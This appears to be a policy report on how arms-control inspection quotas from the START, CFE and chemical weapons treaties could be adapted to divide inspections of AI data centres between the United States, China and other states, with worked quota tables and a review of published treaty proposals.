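Russia wanted relief from START I's restrictions on mobile missiles, partly because they affected only Russian forces. The United States agreed to drop several of them, including permanent monitoring at missile assembly plants. Instead, each side had to give notice at least 48 hours before a missile left its factory, and inspectors could check serial numbers at the bases.

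The Americans could accept this because after 15 years of START they had a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, and Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. An AI agreement would start without such a record, and the computing power inspectors would have to count more than triples every year.

### Proportional quotas for armies

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. About 30 states eventually belonged to it, and an equal inspection quota would have made little sense because some had hundreds of military units and others had only a few.

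Its *Protocol on Inspection* therefore set quotas as a percentage of each state's "objects of verification". An object was usually a regiment, brigade or similar unit that held weapons the treaty limited, but it could also be a storage site, repair unit, training school or airfield. If several objects shared a base, each inspection of one counted separately, so grouping units on one base did not lower a state's quota.

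The percentage depended on the stage of the treaty, and was highest just after the treaty entered into force and just after the three years in which states destroyed their surplus weapons. The example below applies the percentage to three imaginary countries.

| Period | Quota | 400 objects | 60 objects | 5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 | 1 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 40 | 6 | 1 |
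| Following 120 days | 20% | 80 | 12 | 1 |
| Every year after that | 15% | 60 | 9 | 1 |

Every state had to accept at least one inspection of its units a year, so the smallest country has a quota of one even where the percentage gives less. The largest would receive 280 inspections, equal to 70% of its objects, in the first three years and eight months. After that, inspectors would need almost seven years to see every object once.

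The chemical weapons cap of 20 inspections a year would be the same for a country with 400 sites as for one with 1,400. The final CFE quota of 15 percent would allow 60 inspections in the first country and 210 in the second. Under the CFE rule, a unit in a large army is as likely to be visited as one in a medium-sized army, but the rule sets no upper limit on visits to the largest army.

Some of the quota could go to challenge inspections, in which a team searched an area of up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites. From about the fourth year, these could make up as much as 23% of the quota, so the country with 400 objects could receive up to 13 among its 60 visits. A country that wanted to look for hidden tanks therefore had to give up visits to declared units.

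A host was also partly protected from being overwhelmed, because it did not have to admit more than two teams at a time, or slightly more if its quota was very large. A team could stay in the country for up to ten days, with 48 hours for its first inspection and 36 for each later one. It could therefore carry out up to six inspections per trip, so ten trips could use up the quota of 60.

### Who could use another country's quota

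No country had to accept more than half its yearly inspections from the same state. In the example, a single rival could make at most 30 of the 60 visits to the largest army, and at most four of the nine to the medium-sized one. The limit applied to individual countries rather than alliances, so it did not prevent NATO's 16 members in 1990 from dividing all 60 visits among themselves.

The conventional forces treaty also barred a state from inspecting any one ally, meaning a member of its original NATO or Warsaw Pact group, more than five times a year. Inspections by allies counted against the host's quota, so without this limit friendly governments could have filled the quota with easy inspections and kept rivals out. The members of each group decided among themselves who would make which inspections. An AI agreement with a fixed quota would need a similar limit if its members chose the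 sites themselves.

The CFE treaty assigned inspections of troops stationed abroad to the country that owned the units. If inspectors visited an American brigade in Germany, the visit counted against the American quota and American officers hosted that part of the inspection, though Germany still had to let the inspectors into the country. Under the chemical convention's territorial rule, the visit would have counted as an inspection of Germany. An inspection of a data centre in Abu Dhabi full of American-owned chips would count against the American quota under the CFE approach.

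Proportional quotas were easier to accept because the CFE Treaty gave the two alliances equal ceilings, which included 20,000 tanks and 2,000 attack helicopters each, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Once both sides were near their ceilings, equal percentages should have produced fairly similar numbers of inspections. Inspecting the same percentage of AI sites in the United States and China would produce very different numbers of inspections, and there is no obvious reason to expect the two countries to accept equal ceilings on compute.

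### Why governments stopped the inspections

When inspections are reciprocal, a government can respond to another's violation simply by closing its own sites too. A government that obstructs inspections therefore risks losing access to the other side's sites, but a dispute about something else can also quickly end inspections on both sides.

| Date | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Russia suspends the CFE Treaty | NATO's expansion and its members' failure to ratify an updated treaty |
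| November 2011 | The United States, then other NATO members, stop applying the CFE Treaty to Russia | Russia's suspension |
| March 2020 | The United States and Russia pause New START inspections | The pandemic |
| August 2022 | Russia closes its New START sites to inspectors | Unequal access to sites |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends New START | The war in Ukraine and Western support for Kyiv |
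| November 2023 | Russia leaves the CFE Treaty | NATO's expansion, including Finland's entry |
| February 2026 | New START expires | The end of its term, with no replacement |

The table omits the INF Treaty because its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing Russian violations (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). The dispute was about a missile that Washington said the treaty banned.

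### Russia's departure from the CFE Treaty

In 2007 Russia objected to the balance of forces in Europe. Former Warsaw Pact countries had joined NATO, and the three Baltic states, also new NATO members, were not parties to the treaty. An updated version signed in 1999 would have replaced the limits on the old blocs with limits on each country, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia also thought it unfair that the treaty restricted where it could put forces on its own territory.

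That last point was a complaint about the fairness of the weapons limits, not the inspections. The suspension still ended inspections, because Russia stopped admitting inspection teams and stopped sending the data they were supposed to check.

The other members kept sending Russia their own data for almost four years, in the hope that it would return. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop sending data and accepting Russian inspections, and its allies followed. By then Russia had lost little from its decision, which suggests that the threat of losing access was too weak to keep it in the treaty.

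The remaining members went on inspecting each other until 2023. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November that year, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. With about 30 members, the treaty could keep operating for 16 years after its most important member stopped taking part, although its inspections gave the others no new information about the army that worried them most. An AI agreement would lose more of its value if either China or the United States left, because inspections in the other members would not reveal what the departed rival was training.

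### How New START inspections ended

The two countries agreed to the first pause in inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and from 2021 they discussed how to restart them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022). They also extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, so neither was trying to leave it at that point.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries made travel harder by imposing sanctions and closing their airspace to Russian aircraft. That summer the United States tried to conduct an inspection in Russia. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports Moscow's complaint that the attempt came without prior notice and before the two sides had resolved their problems.

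On 8 August Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) cited a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows such exemptions in exceptional cases. The ministry said in the same statement, as quoted by Bugos and Foye, that American terms for restarting inspections would "effectively deprive the Russian Federation of the right to carry out inspections" on American territory. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov blamed sanctions in particular, saying they made inspections in the United States unreasonably difficult, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

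This is the only reason in the table that was mainly about how inspections fell on the two sides. The treaty still gave each country 18 visits a year, but Russia claimed that only the United States could use its share. The United States replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

The complaint had some basis, since a Russian team needed visas, a flight route and a way to pay its expenses. But problems like these have practical solutions, and Russia did not pursue them for long. In November 2022 it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that was due to discuss restarting inspections. The United States wanted inspections to resume before it would negotiate a successor treaty. Unequal access was probably both a real grievance and a useful legal justification for a decision Russia had wider reasons to make.

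An inspection quota in an AI agreement would be useful only to the extent that inspectors could reach the sites, and the United States and China already restrict each other's technology workers and companies. Negotiators could include standing visas, agreed flight routes and exemptions from sanctions. The INF Treaty, for example, provided standing clearances for inspection flights, each of which would otherwise have needed diplomatic approval taking up to 30 days.

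On 31 January 2023 the United States formally found that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections, and on 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, as NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records. Putin mostly cited the war. He said it was absurd for the West to seek Russia's strategic defeat and still expect to visit its nuclear bases, and he accused Western countries of helping Ukraine attack airfields used by Russian strategic bombers. He also repeated the complaint that the United States was blocking Russian inspections, but by then it was secondary.

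Moscow had come to fear that inspectors might learn something useful for an attack. Cutting the inspection quota from 18 to ten would not have addressed that fear.

The United States retaliated in June 2023. It stopped sending Russia most notifications about its own missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and refused to issue new ones. American officials said they would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, although it said it would keep to the limits on the number of weapons until the treaty expired.

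Both countries had similar numbers of sites by then, so they lost roughly equal access. But under an AI agreement, if both governments closed their data centres to inspectors, China would lose access to about seven times as much computing power as the United States would. Washington could therefore threaten closure more effectively, which may give Beijing a reason to prefer international inspectors to an arrangement that either rival can shut down.

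New START expired on 5 February 2026, six years after its last inspection. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries had already used. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Those talks produced no deal. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the limits in place, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A Russian source told the newspaper that no dialogue was taking place.

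China belonged to none of these treaties, so it has never exchanged missile inspections with the United States under an equal quota. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention inspections, and the governments set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

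## The chemical formula applied to AI data centres

The rules for inspecting chemical plants are precise enough to apply to another industry. If an AI agreement copied them, the United States and China could own 85% of the inspectable data centres but host less than a quarter of the inspections. The remaining inspections would go to countries with one data centre each.

These figures come from an invented example with 100 inspectable sites. The United States has 70 of them, China has 15, and 15 other countries have one each. The American and Chinese numbers are close to some estimates of the two countries' shares of AI compute, but real site counts differ, as shown later in this section.

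### Nine visits out of 39

The table applies the chemical convention's per-state cap and its limit of two inspections per site, and rounds fractions down.

| | United States | China | Each other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 70 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 + 5% of sites | 6.5 | 3.75 | 3.05 |
| Rounded down | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| After the limit of two per site | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest share of sites visited in a year | 9% | 20% | 100% |
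| Years to visit every site once | about 12 | 5 | less than 1 |

The 15 smaller countries can together receive 30 visits, which makes the worldwide maximum 39. The United States and China account for nine of these, or 23%.

No country has enough sites to reach the ceiling of 20 inspections. The result is lopsided because of the flat allowance of three inspections, which makes up half of the American maximum and nearly all of every other country's.

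### Running the lottery

The cap sets a maximum, and the OPCW chooses where to send inspectors by lottery. Each country gets geographical points of 1 + ½√(number of sites) and technical points of 1 + ½√(sum of relevance scores). Its chance in each draw is the average of its share of all geographical points and its share of all technical points.

An AI agreement would need its own relevance score, perhaps based on computing power. Suppose all sites are in a single pool, where every American and Chinese site scores 100 and every other site scores 10. The calculation is then as follows.

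| | United States | China | Each other country | Other countries together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 70 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Square root of sites | 8.37 | 3.87 | 1 | |
| Geographical points | 5.18 | 2.94 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Share of geographical points | 16.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 73.5% |
| Sum of relevance scores | 7,000 | 1,500 | 10 | |
| Square root of that sum | 83.7 | 38.7 | 3.16 | |
| Technical points | 42.8 | 20.4 | 2.58 | 38.7 |
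| Share of technical points | 42.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 38.0% |
| Average of the two shares | 29.5% | 14.8% | 3.7% | 55.7% |

The United States and China have 85% of the sites but would receive about 27% of the draws if only geographical points counted. Adding relevance scores raises their share to 44%. Even then, the only data centre in a small country is almost nine times as likely to be picked in each draw as any one American site, although its relevance score is a tenth as high.

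Higher scores for American and Chinese sites would help only to a limited extent, because geography counts for half of the result. Even if those scores rose without limit and the other countries' technical share shrank to almost nothing, the 15 small countries would keep half of their 73.5% geographic share, or about 37% of the draws.

With 20 visits a year, the lottery would send an average of 5.9 to the United States, 3.0 to China and 11.1 to the rest. The American and Chinese averages are almost exactly at the cap, so any visits beyond 20 would go to the 15 small countries. Nearly doubling the number of visits to 39 would add no inspections in either of the two countries that matter most.

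The single pool simplifies the OPCW's method, which takes 85% of the draws for unvisited sites from a pool containing each country's top-scoring third. The OPCW's rounding rules would put a country's only site in the middle pool, which gets 10% of the draws. Under these rules, if scores vary enough to rank the sites, the United States would receive about 60% of the draws in the first year, China 33% and all other countries 7%.

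The cap would undo what looks like a large improvement. Out of 20 visits, the United States would be due 12 but could accept only six, and China would be due between six and seven but could accept only three. If the surplus went to the other countries, they would again receive 11. They have only 15 data centres between them, so by the second year most of their visits would be repeats.

### Other ways to divide the visits

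Negotiators could choose a different rule. The next table compares six rules using the same invented example. Where a rule does not set the number of visits, the total is 39, the most the chemical cap allows. The last two columns give the chance that inspectors visit a particular site during a three-month training run, if visits fall at random times.

| Rule | Visits in the US | Visits in China | Visits elsewhere | Chance for a US site | Chance for a Chinese site |
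|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical cap | 6 | 3 | 30 | 2% | 5% |
| Equal quota of ten for each rival | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4% | 17% |
| In proportion to sites | 27 | 6 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| In proportion to compute | 28 | 4 | 7 | 10% | 7% |
| Two visits per site, no state cap | 140 | 30 | 30 | 44% | 44% |
| Every site every month | 840 | 180 | 180 | 100% | 100% |

A three-month training run is harder to detect than a chemical plant, because an inspector who arrives a year late may still find the plant's equipment, but a finished run leaves only files and records. The low percentages matter less if operators must keep trustworthy logs of large computing jobs, because inspectors could then discover a run after it had ended. Without such logs, inspections under the first four rules would miss most forbidden runs at declared sites.

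The United States would benefit most from the chemical cap. At least 64 of its 70 sites would go unvisited each year, compared with 12 of China's 15. A small country would have reason to ask why its one modest data centre receives two visits when a much larger American one will probably receive none.

Equal quotas, which the missile treaties used, also favour the United States by share of sites inspected. Ten visits to each country would cover 14% of American sites and 67% of Chinese ones. China might accept this if it cared mainly about the number of visits, or about the principle that neither rival should host more than the other. But equal quotas leave out third countries, so a company could avoid inspection by renting chips in one of them.

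Dividing visits in proportion to sites would give every site the same chance of inspection, which is probably the easiest principle to defend in public. The United States would host more than four times as many visits as China. With 39 visits, inspectors would miss about 60% of the sites in each country every year. The rule also favours a country that concentrates its chips in a few enormous sites, because a small site adds as much to a country's quota as the largest one.

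A quota based on compute would fix that problem, but negotiators would first have to agree on how much compute each country has. The table uses the 2026 shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China. Epoch AI's older figure of 15% would give China six visits instead of four. A government could also reduce its quota by declaring fewer chips, which would leave inspectors fewer visits to find the undeclared ones.

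The next rule in the table keeps the limit of two visits per site but drops the state cap, so no country would receive relief for having a large industry. It would allow up to two hundred visits, which is affordable by the standards of existing treaties, since the OPCW aimed for that many at chemical plants worldwide in some recent years. The actual number would depend on the budget. If there were money for only 39 visits and inspectors chose sites at random, the result would be the same as dividing the visits among countries in proportion to their sites.

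Monthly visits are the only rule in the table certain to put an inspector on site during a three-month run. This would mean 1,200 visits a year, 70% of them in the United States. If each took eight inspector-days, like a short OPCW visit to an ordinary plant, the total would be 9,600 inspector-days, more than four times what the OPCW used for all its industry inspections in 2024. With enough notice, an operator could still pause a run or move it elsewhere, so the effectiveness of even monthly visits depends on what inspectors can check once they arrive.

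### The same steps with real sites

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres allows the same exercise with real sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart that uses a September 2026 copy of the database, shows 86 sites, three of them in China, but gives no American total. The data file behind the chart, Globaia (2026), ranks the sites by the compute they will have when complete, and 30 of the 36 smallest are American. If the same proportion holds among the other 50, the United States has about 72 sites and the rest of the world apart from China has about 11.

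An error in the count of American sites would hardly affect the cap, which is six visits for any count from 60 to 79. At least seven of the 86 sites are outside the United States, so it has at most 79.

The table assumes that the 11 remaining sites are in 11 different countries. It uses the same relevance scores as before, 100 for American and Chinese sites and 10 for the others.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
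|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | about 72 | 3 | about 11 |
| Maximum visits under the chemical cap | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Share of geographical points | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Share of draws with relevance scores | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| 39 visits in proportion to sites | 33 | 1 | 5 |
| 39 visits in proportion to compute | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Every site every month | 864 | 36 | 132 |

The caps for the United States and China are the same as in the invented example, although China now has three sites instead of 15. Inspectors could visit each Chinese site once a year but only about 8% of the American ones. In the lottery, a Chinese site would be about six times as likely to be drawn as an American one. An equal quota of ten visits would be even more lopsided, because Chinese sites would receive an average of more than three visits each per year.

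China's interests also change with the counts used. In the invented example, it would receive fewer visits under a quota based on compute than under one based on sites. With the real counts, it would receive four visits under the compute rule and one under the site rule. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want to know how many sites China was going to declare before choosing between the two rules.

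The number of other countries affects the lottery more than the number of their sites, because every country starts with a full geographical point. If the 11 other sites were in five countries instead of 11, the American share of geographical points would rise from 22% to 33% and the Chinese share from 8% to 12%.

These counts are far from complete, especially for China. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute by 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Epoch AI also includes smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States, to make the coverage more balanced. If the same minimum size applied everywhere, the American share of sites would probably be higher.

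How much the gaps matter depends on the rule. If China turned out to have 20 large sites instead of three, the cap would give it four visits a year instead of three, while a rule requiring monthly inspections of every site would give it 240 instead of 36. A cap is therefore fairly safe for a country that does not know how many sites it will have to declare in ten years, and it gives that country little reason to hide any. It also rewards padding, because a government that added 20 unimportant data centres to its declaration would accept at most one more visit and make each of its important sites less likely to be inspected.

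The 13 sites that Epoch AI has added since September could raise the American cap to seven visits at most. The 86 sites in the September copy had about 14 million H100-equivalents of compute, and Globaia's file projects 64 million for the same sites by 2029. A rule that counts sites would still allow the same number of visits, even though those sites would have more than four times as much compute.

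### Concentrating on the largest sites

Frontier compute is much more concentrated than the chemical industry, so inspectors could cover a large share of it by visiting a few sites often, an option the OPCW lacks. Epoch AI counts 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of power. The five largest, all in the United States, have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28%. Inspecting each of those five every month would take sixty visits a year.

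If the relevance score in the chemical lottery were a site's power capacity, Colossus 2, the largest site, would have roughly a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one of the six visits allowed in the United States each year. Letting inspectors choose the sites would be far more effective, since they could use the first five visits on the five largest.

But this would be the most lopsided arrangement, because all of those visits would be to American sites. If the only aim were to monitor the most compute with the fewest inspectors, inspections would start in the United States and reach China late. Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, while the fifth-largest American site by compute has 769,000. American negotiators would therefore have a reason to prefer a lottery, while Chinese negotiators would have a reason to argue for inspecting the sites with the most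 chips.

### Where to set the threshold

An agreement would have to say how large a data centre must be before its owner has to declare it. The next table shows how lowering that threshold would affect both countries. The first three rows use the compute each site is expected to have when complete. The last row uses *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a tally by the data centre company TRG Datacenters. It appears to draw on Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters and includes much smaller clusters than the other rows.

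| Threshold | US sites | Chinese sites | US cap | Chinese cap | Monthly visits, US | Monthly visits, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100-equivalents | about 45 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 540 | 12 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 62 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 744 | 24 |
| All 86 sites in the September list | about 72 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 864 | 36 |
| Clusters of many sizes (2025) | 187 | 230 | 12 | 14 | 2,244 | 2,760 |

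(The monthly columns give the yearly total if inspectors visit every site once a month.)

Nearly all the declared sites are American if the threshold is high, but if it is low enough, China has more sites than the United States and has to accept more visits under every rule based on the number of sites. The 230 Chinese clusters in the last row have a combined capacity of only about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the American total in the same tally. This is an average of about 1,700 per cluster in China, compared with 212,000 in the United States.

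The last row is rough evidence. The tally seems to include planned clusters, because its figure for the United Arab Emirates is 23 million H100-equivalents, far more than the country has running. Epoch AI has also retired the older database in favour of the newer one. But the direction is probably right, since China has spread a fairly small amount of compute over many places. A low threshold would help the United States if it wanted to equalise the number of visits, though inspectors would spend much of their time on clusters too small for frontier training.

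The unit of measurement matters almost as much as the number. These are five of the sites in Globaia's September file.

| Site | Country | AI chips | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 213,211 | 169 | 31,885 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 154,747 | 242 | 117,231 |
| Google Waltham Cross | Britain | 133,385 | 88 | 123,800 |
| Meta Jeffersonville | United States | 80,486 | 178 | 203,133 |
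| Meta Los Lunas | United States | 39,453 | 87 | 99,545 |

A threshold of 100,000 chips would cover both Chinese sites and neither American one. A threshold of 100 megawatts would cover both Chinese sites and Jeffersonville. A computing-power threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would exclude Zhangbei. Zhangbei uses about twice as much power as Los Lunas and has five times as many chips, but it has less than a third of the computing power because its chips are Nvidia's H20, a much weaker model. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to insist on a threshold measured in computing power.

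Los Lunas would also fall below that threshold, by less than 0.5%, but nobody outside Meta can tell from a satellite image whether it does. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the compute estimate is equally uncertain, the site could have between about 71,000 and 139,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors might have to visit sites just below the threshold to confirm that they belong there, which would extend the burden to sites the agreement was supposed to exempt.

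If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents in operation, Horinger would go from declarable to exempt and back within four months. In September the file listed about 117,000 in operation there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, lowered the figure to 81,000. It estimates that another building will start operating around 22 December 2026 and raise the total to 104,000.

### One campus or several sites

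It is also unclear whether Horinger should count as one site or several. It has three zones, two of which have enough cooling for AI work. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner, and its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometres apart. A treaty might instead count each building separately, much as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted each military unit on a shared base.

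Globaia's file gives the number of operating buildings at each site. The table applies both ways of counting to the 36 smallest sites, as if no others existed.

| | United States | China | Four other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Operating buildings | 55 | 10 | 6 |
| Cap, counting sites | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Cap, counting buildings | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Monthly visits in a year, counting sites | 360 | 24 | 48 |
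| Monthly visits in a year, counting buildings | 660 | 120 | 72 |

Under the cap, counting each building as a separate site adds one visit in the United States and none in China. American coverage falls from 13% (four visits to 30 sites) to 9% (five visits to 55 buildings). A visit to a whole campus would take longer, so the real loss of coverage depends on how much of a campus inspectors can see in the time allowed.

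Monthly visits have the opposite effect. The American total nearly doubles, while the Chinese total increases fivefold, because the two Chinese sites average five buildings each and the American sites average fewer than two. The sample omits the larger American campuses, which probably have more buildings, so the full list might narrow the difference.

A government would therefore want each campus to count as several sites under a cap, but as one site under a rule that sends inspectors to every site. One report suggests that Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, though Epoch AI describes that expansion as unconfirmed. The chemical rules would allow at most two visits a year if Horinger counted as one site. Monthly inspections would mean 12 visits a year if it counted as one site, and 600 if each of the 50 buildings counted separately.

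## How proposed AI agreements assign inspections

Researchers have published several designs for inspecting AI data centres under an international agreement. Most describe what inspectors should check in far more detail than how to divide the visits between countries.

Two of the designs centre on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines a weaker agreement, in which both countries keep developing AI but declare their large training runs to each other.

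Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025) proposes an agency that would probably start among American allies, without China. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose a new inspectorate for a treaty with many members. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes equipment that could let a state prove what its data centres have computed, whoever does the checking.

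| Proposal | Who is inspected | By whom | How often | On unequal burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Every sizeable group of AI chips in member states | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Continuously, plus up to 20 challenge inspections per state a year | Lighter checks at sensitive sites might look unfair |
| Harack and colleagues | AI data centres, including small ones | Left open | Intensively at first, then occasionally | Not covered in the discussion of inspectors |
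| Belfield | The largest clusters only | An international agency | No rate given | Not covered in the discussion of inspections |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | The top tier of facilities, and any site that raises an alarm | A new international inspectorate | Routine visits at no stated rate, others when triggered | Not discussed |
| Daley | Companies and operators with large clusters | A secretariat that both countries govern | When records suggest a violation | The country in the lead may have less to gain |

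### Constant inspection under two governments

The MIRI draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model close to the frontier in 2025. Visits every few months could not enforce such a low limit. By the draft's figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about two years to reach it, but 100,000 of them would need less than three hours if an operator could spread the work perfectly.

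Scher and colleagues propose continuous verification at every declared facility. The technical body could station resident inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun computations that the operator has declared. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Members would have to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to do so and would update the register at least every 90 days. With a threshold this low, China might well declare more clusters than the United States. But the technical body could order a state to move its chips into fewer buildings, and groups smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move even without an order. The Chinese clusters in the 2025 tally used earlier averaged about 1,700 H100-equivalents,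 so many of them are probably smaller than 1,000. China might therefore bear more of the disruption in the first months, and the United States more of the permanent inspection presence afterwards.

That presence has no cap per country, so it grows with the number of facilities. The draft cites as a precedent the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power station. Applied to the 86 large sites on Epoch AI's September list, that rate would put about 144 resident inspectors in the United States and six in China.

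The inspections would cover people as well as buildings. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers in member states and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate how many people this might involve by adding up the contributors that six leading developers listed for recent models, which gives 2,708. About 80% are from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the rest from three Chinese developers. The count leaves out companies that publish no such lists, including Anthropic and xAI, so the true American share may be higher.

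The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory but does not limit routine ones. The chemical weapons ceiling is also 20, but it applies to routine inspections and not to challenge inspections. An equal limit makes more sense for challenge inspections. If inspectors are always present at declared sites, challenge inspections are mainly a search for undeclared chips, and a country with few declared data centres could have as many hidden ones as a country with 70.

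The 20 inspections might never happen, though. Each one needs the consensus of an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the suspected state must also approve the inspectors, and it has 24 hours to let them in once the council agrees to the inspection.

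Other members would have much less say. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing. A French company training a model of this size would need both signatures, but France would have no equivalent right over American or Chinese runs. In return, the council's members would fund the regular budget, so at the start the United States and China would pay for the inspections as well as host most of them.

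The draft's articles do not adjust for the much larger number of American sites. The fairness concern in its commentary is about the lighter checks the draft would allow at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Lighter checks might persuade security agencies to accept the agreement, but according to the commentary, other parties could see them as unfair. Each government would also have a reason to call as many of its sites sensitive as it could.

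### An agency without China

Belfield would start with much lighter oversight. His agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain, Japan and other governments have set up to test new models. It would first agree on safety standards and check the documents companies had promised to publish, then add remote monitoring. Belfield describes the last step, visits to data centres, as a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA agreed its standard inspection rules only 13 years after its founding.

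Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might examine just a few randomly chosen chips or racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten big companies.

He thinks China would probably stay out because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Without China, the inspections would be even more concentrated in the United States. American companies would open their data centers to allied inspectors, while their Chinese competitors would not be inspected.

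The agency's main incentive for accepting inspections would have little effect on the United States, the country with the most inspections. Belfield would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant, which gives a chip importer such as the United Arab Emirates a strong reason to admit inspectors. The United States is home to the companies that design most of these chips, so it would need another reason to want inspections, such as stopping other countries from undercutting its safety rules. Belfield accepts that critics might compare the export rule to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and call it an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a technology and those that are not.

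An arrangement like this could work for safety standards that the United States wanted to keep anyway. It seems poorly suited to a limit on training, because allied inspectors would tell the United States nothing about what China was doing, and a limit that bound only American companies would shrink their lead.

### Whose inspectors?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for precedents in a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms used inspectors from the parties and 4.9% used inspectors from an institution. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The researchers take this as strong support for an institutional inspectorate in a multilateral AI treaty.

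The figures clearly support only a weaker claim, that two states dealing only with each other have almost never handed inspections to a third party. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases, so the parties presumably supplied their own in most of the rest, as they did for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The database also counts mechanisms, not treaties, so a treaty with many inspection provisions carries more weight than one with few.

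An AI agreement could have 100 members, with most of its inspectors going to two of them. The Uppsala team gives two reasons for having an institution. The first is that large numbers of states cannot easily coordinate visits to one another, but this reason is much weaker if only two members have many sites. The second is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. This matters more when the accuser and the accused are the two strongest members and the other 98 have to decide whom to believe.

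The United States and China would each most trust evidence from their own inspectors, but those inspectors would also be the visitors best placed to use whatever else they saw in the other country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse individual inspectors in advance. If an AI agreement gave both countries that right and they refused each other's nationals, the inspectors at nearly all the important sites would come from third countries.

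Neutral countries have few people with the right experience. All six developers in the MIRI count are American or Chinese, so a neutral inspectorate would have to recruit from the industries it was inspecting or train its own staff. It would also struggle to match industry pay. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years.

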